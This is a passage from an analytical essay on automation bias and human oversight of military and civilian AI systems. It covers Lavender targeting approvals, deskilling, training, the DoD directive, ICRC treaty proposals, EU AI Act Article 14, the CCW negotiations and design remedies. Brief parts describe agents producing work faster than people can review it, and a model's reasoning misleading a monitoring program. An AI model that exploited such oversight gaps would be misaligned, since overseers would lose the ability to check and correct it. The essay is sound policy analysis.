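In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They argued that following wrong advice and failing to notice a fault both depend partly on attention. Some apparent deference may therefore be inattention, as when a pilot glances at a gauge without taking in the reading.

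### Time, volume and Lavender

Software that finds targets faster gives the people who check those targets more work. Kahn and colleagues describe how an American Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of the original 2,000 were presumably gathering and sorting information rather than approving strikes. But some of them must have noticed mistakes while sorting it, and 20 people have far fewer chances to do so.

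The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They said that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

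An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could review 180 in an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes. Checking that the target is a man stops a strike only when the software has marked a woman, so the officer would approve nearly all 18.

The Israeli army denied the account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation in the Washington Post, and conclude that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

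The 20-second figure remains uncertain because the six people may have described what some units did, not what the army required. But the accounts disagree less about the cause than they seem to. Abraham's sources said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the reasons behind them. If commanders accept a known error rate and set the pace, an officer who approves a wrong target is carrying out a policy. Kahn and colleagues also write, more generally, that orders to trust software too much would be a failure of senior leaders, not of the operator.

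People who supervise AI agents in civilian work face a similar problem. An agent is a program that carries out a many-step task, such as rewriting a company's software, and often stops to ask its user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who get request after request stop reading what they approve. Agents also produce plans, messages and code faster than anyone can review them. Experienced programmers cope by assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes the tests.

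*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment, so it cannot show how often people approve harmful actions. Many of its examples come from users' own accounts. An experiment could largely settle the question by hiding harmful steps among an agent's ordinary requests and counting how many its supervisors stopped after ten minutes, a day and a month of supervising.

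### Lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that using AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it, including critical thinking and noticing when something looks wrong. Beginners may never acquire these abilities if an agent does the work they would have learned from.

Some of the best direct evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the months afterwards.

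The doctors were experienced, and the change took only a few months. But the researchers did not assign the software at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it affects oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably also notice fewer of those the software misses.

Armies would find it hard to detect that officers had lost skill at choosing targets themselves. A hospital can compare examinations done with and without the software every month, but an officer who has approved a machine's targets for five years may never have to choose one alone until the system fails.

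### No independent information

An attentive, skilled officer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong target if everything on the screen comes from the machine. For example, if an automated gun targets a van because the gun's list of permitted vehicles is out of date, an officer who checks the van against the same list will approve the mistake. Spending longer on the record would not have helped at Minab, because the record itself was wrong.

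People also rely more on advice when they cannot check it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, some of which hid a feature completely. This may be reasonable, because advice is more useful to someone who can see less. But it also means that overseers are more likely to follow the machine when they are less able to correct it.

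More explanation from the machine does not necessarily help. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitoring program, and it could have misled a human reader too, because it contained the mistaken belief that caused the harm. Petrov had a better check in the ground radars, which did not depend on the satellites.

Giving overseers independent information is not enough to prevent these errors either. The students in Skitka's study had gauges on the same screen as the aid and knew the gauges were perfectly reliable, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

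### What training can change

Governments have relied heavily on training to address this problem. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI under which states should train the people who use or approve these systems, partly to reduce automation bias. Kahn argues that armies are well placed to do this because they have far more control over how their members train and work than a company has over its customers.

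Skitka's second experiment tested three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. The second group learned that they must check, and followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The third group also learned about the two errors people tend to make with such aids and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

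None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not flag them. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives a person something to doubt, but without an alert they have to keep looking for a problem with no sign that there is one. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias and that it affected experts as well as beginners. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained group followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

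Training probably helps more with lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. An army could have officers choose some targets without software and compare the results. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. An army that bought such a system to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for that training.

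An army also has to measure how its training affects officers' responses to correct proposals, because officers who learn to distrust a machine may veto more of its sound advice as well as more of its mistakes. The West Point experiment cannot show whether this happened with the cadets.

Training does not give an officer more time or a second source of information. Before the Minab strike, officers already had warnings about old records. A course on automation bias would have added another warning without giving them more time to act on it.

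## Which limits on autonomy the argument supports

A rule can give an overseer time and information that training cannot. For example, a government could require officers to compare every target with a recent image, or ban weapons that attack a second time without new orders. The first rule works only if officers look at the images, but a weapon built to stop after one attack will stop even if nobody is watching.

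### Five kinds of limit

Limits on autonomy differ in what they ask people to do, and therefore in which human failures they can prevent:

| Limit | What people must do | Guards against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | An overseer agrees to every attack | Earlier mistakes that the overseer can see | An overseer who defers, hurries or sees only the machine's data |
| Supervision with a stop control | An overseer watches and intervenes | A long run of errors | The first error, and an overseer who looks away |
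| Bounds set in advance | A commander fixes the target type, area, duration and number of engagements | Errors that continue because nobody stops them | Badly chosen bounds, and errors within good ones |
| Proof of reliability before use | Testers measure error rates in realistic conditions | Mistakes in design and training data | Old records and use in untested conditions |
| Prohibition | Nobody builds or uses the weapon | Every mistake that needs the weapon to do harm | Mistakes by the soldiers who do the job instead |

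If the overseer is inattentive, requiring approval for each target is safer than supervision, because the weapon does not fire until the overseer approves. Requiring approval helps much less if the overseer is hurried, since an officer who approves 180 targets in an hour has still complied with the rule.

Bounds limit the harm from a fault even if nobody notices it. If each of the 50 faulty guns in the earlier example had to stop after one engagement until an officer reset it, they would fire on at most 50 vans, however long the officer was away. If all the guns shared a limit of five engagements, they would fire on at most five. But an attacker who knew about the shared limit could use it up with five empty vans and then send a truck bomb.

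Someone also has to choose the bounds and build them into the machine, which Knight Capital failed to do with its $2 million limit.

Proof of reliability also depends on limiting the conditions of use. Passing 3,000 trials at a desert outpost is very weak evidence that a gun will be reliable at a city checkpoint, so permission to use it should cover only conditions like those in the trials. A prohibition avoids all these difficulties, but it leads to more deaths if the sentries shoot more innocent drivers than the guns would.

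### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive includes every kind of limit in the table except a general prohibition. A revision was due in early September 2026. The 2023 version's best-known requirement, for "appropriate levels of human judgment", does little to prevent inattention. A commander can meet it before launch, so an operator who later stops watching has not necessarily broken the rule.

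The directive limits autonomy more through a less famous requirement, that weapons complete their engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that fits what commanders and operators intended. If a weapon cannot do this, it must stop or get further input from an operator. This limit works without anyone watching the weapon, but the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a hurried commander could authorise too long a period and too large an area.

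The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons require. A government at war has reasons to want such a waiver, but the waiver lets leaders skip a check when they are under the most pressure to skip it, as commanders reportedly were before the strike at Minab.

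### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty with more specific limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and on weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they attack. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off, and a weapon that nobody could switch off would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

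Another limit would allow the weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon might identify the bus correctly but have no information about who was using it that day. This limit guards against out-of-date information, because a warship is much less likely than a building to have been converted to civilian use, for example as a school.

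Most of the proposed limits would still work if the overseer were inattentive. For hurried overseers, the ICRC argues from existing law that an army must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and that it cannot excuse the lack of a human check by pointing to the weapon's speed. If a feasible alternative weapon would have let a person intervene, the law may require the army to use it.

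The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia would have broken at least two of these rules, since a gas station's propane tanks are not military by nature and there were civilians nearby. The rules would have done less to prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, because limiting a weapon to missile targets does not help when its software mistakes a jet for a missile. The rules would not have applied at Minab, because the ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems.

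Many armies already keep to similar limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and people supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. A treaty would therefore cost armies less in what they do now than in what they might do later. (Mines are the main exception, since they are simple autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.)

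Mines are also the ICRC's main evidence that restrictions may not be enough. A 1980 protocol restricted them, and a 1996 amendment added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they stay active. Most states judged this inadequate and agreed in 1997 to ban mines that a person sets off. This history is strong evidence against relying on limits that people must maintain, such as a fence, but weaker evidence against a timer that disables a drone after an hour, because the timer needs no maintenance once the drone is in the air.

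The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on the danger of mistaken attacks. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Nobody has shown that a machine can recognise these people as reliably as soldiers do, so the argument from human error supports the ban for now. If a machine were shown to do so, supporters of a permanent ban would have to rely mainly on the argument from dignity.

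### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in courts, policing and medicine. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee these systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The article also mentions automation bias by name, as something overseers should "remain aware" of.

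Awareness is a weak remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about such errors did not reduce how many events they missed. Another part of the act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not set a minimum time per decision or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could argue that someone with ten seconds per case cannot oversee effectively, but the text leaves that to interpretation.

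Article 14 has a stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This protects better against one careless overseer, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 would therefore cover a program that advises a European judge, but not one that an army uses only to choose targets.

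### American and Chinese statements

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. The statement is not a treaty, but it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. It does not cover the information a leader would use to decide. If a warning system falsely reported an attack, as Petrov's did, and a president had ten minutes to respond, the decision would still be under human control.

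Xi and President Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

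Even if put in writing, "involved" would be a weak standard. The officers who approved the strike at Minab were involved, and so is anyone who approves a target after 20 seconds. The statements could still be useful if they led to talks about how much time and information a person needs to judge a target.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

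The parties instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They will decide after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which retells a report in the Guardian, quotes the mandate as "to elaborate by consensus". If that wording is accurate, a government that objects to binding rules can object again in 2028.

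This is a small step beyond the group's previous task, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". The group finished that task on 4 September, when it adopted a report by consensus. The experts now have to write the instrument itself, although its legal status is still undecided.

The outcome was weaker than two earlier proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference kept Schialer's two-year timeline but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

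Accounts differ on who was responsible. JURIST names both the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. The Guardian's report, as Bot Mutiny retells it, emphasises Russia's objections.

The main positions were already clear at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia called human control important but said governments should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. China supported developing rules under the convention and wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes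 to the experts' text, and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the remaining disputes.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

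If human error is the reason to limit autonomy, the content of the instrument will matter as well as its legal status. A December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A government could read that as requiring a rested officer with up-to-date images, or as permitting a commander to launch a drone and stop supervising it. Earlier drafts also limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but according to the ICRC that limit was gone by this summer. A binding treaty without such bounds might prevent fewer mistakes than a voluntary code that included them and that armies followed.

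### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Officials can then defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it. The public feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, the overseer takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

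Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then be able to review the agency's case and reject it. An army that put an officer in charge of an automated gun would have to show how often such officers stop the gun from mistakenly firing on a van. If it could not, it would have to justify the gun without counting the officer as a safeguard.

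This fits the evidence on overseers better than Article 14 does. But Green wrote about civilian government, and an army cannot publish how its weapons fail without helping the enemy. A parliamentary committee or an independent testing agency could review the evidence in secret, though outsiders would then have to trust the reviewers.

His proposal also has a drawback if agencies apply it only to new systems. A hospital could go on missing cancers for years because it had not yet proved that its doctors could oversee a better program. A fair version would require the same evidence about the people who do the work now, as Heller does for soldiers.

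### Design remedies and their costs

An institution that accepted Green's demand would need ways to improve oversight and measure the result. One way to improve oversight is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate the problem. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

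Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded their own answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, though they took no longer. In the veto condition, this raises both the share of wrong proposals that the overseer blocks (*d*) and the share of right ones (*f*). The method therefore suits decisions in which a wrong action does far more harm than a missed one, but an officer who has only two seconds to decide cannot use it.

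Supervisors can also plant errors to keep overseers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Airports therefore insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

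A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. The practice mostly made people more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one. An army that planted errors should therefore also expect more mistaken vetoes.

If a machine errs once in 1,000 proposals, adding 20 planted errors to each 1,000 would raise the share of wrong proposals from 0.1 to about 2 per cent and add only 2 per cent to the overseer's work. It would also help estimate how many real errors the overseer catches. An overseer who stopped 60 of 100 planted errors would probably stop between 50 and 70 per cent of similar real errors. But testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Tests with weapons also need a safeguard that blocks the strike if the overseer approves a planted target.

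Practising without the machine's help addresses the loss of skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. Overseers need to practise similar skills, because their job is to notice when something is wrong. Unaided practice on live cases can be risky, since a doctor doing a bowel examination could miss growths that the machine would have caught. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids that risk.

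Another remedy is to add a second reviewer, but this helps only if the two judge independently, which the paired students in Skitka's experiment did not. Suppose two reviewers work separately, each vetoes 60 per cent of wrong proposals and 10 per cent of right ones, and either can stop an attack. If their mistakes are independent, together they stop 84 per cent of the wrong proposals and 19 per cent of the right ones.

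If a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, adding the second overseer is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 7.1 times as much harm as blocking a right one, even before counting the delay. For the first overseer, the threshold was about 3.2 times. A ratio that high may be reasonable for a strike on a building, but hardly for missile defence. If both overseers rely on the same outdated record, the second gives no extra protection against errors caused by that record.

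### Control before use

All of these remedies assume that an overseer has time to act. Some philosophers argue that people can control a machine without being in the loop, if they make the right decisions beforehand. An article in *Ethics and Information Technology* defended this position in 2026. An earlier paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), set two conditions for control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action.

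Human control seems to depend on whether informed decisions shape the outcome, not on whether someone gives final approval. A captain might switch on a missile defence for one hour, after checking that no airliners are due and limiting the system to fast objects heading for her ship. Nobody approves the individual shots, but what the system fires at depends on her decisions and her reasons for them. An officer who approves a list of strangers as targets, spending 20 seconds on each, is in the loop but has less control than she does.

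According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the CCW experts asked governments in 2025 whether people could exercise control "in a more indirect manner", before a system selects its target. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier decisions cannot substitute for control during use, and that armies may need to run these systems at human speed. The ICRC similarly argues that advance instructions "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". The laws of war require an army to call off an attack if it becomes clearly unlawful, which a sleeping captain cannot do.

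This objection is more serious the more that can change after the system starts. If there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that civilians enter an area that was empty, the risk over 24 hours is about 38 per cent. The captain's judgement could be good enough for an hour at sea but not for a day near a town. Philosophers who defend prior control therefore have reason to support tight limits on where and for how long a system can operate.

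Prior control also depends on fallible people. The captain may have an old flight schedule, or be as rushed as the commanders were before Minab. But a colleague can check her plan before the system is active, when a mistake can still be corrected without harm. Once the system is active, its bounds limit the damage from any mistakes they both missed.

The argument from human error is compatible with prior control for a weapon that must act within seconds, provided that testers have measured its errors and commanders keep it within tight limits. This reasoning does not apply to a planned strike on a building, because officers usually have time to check.
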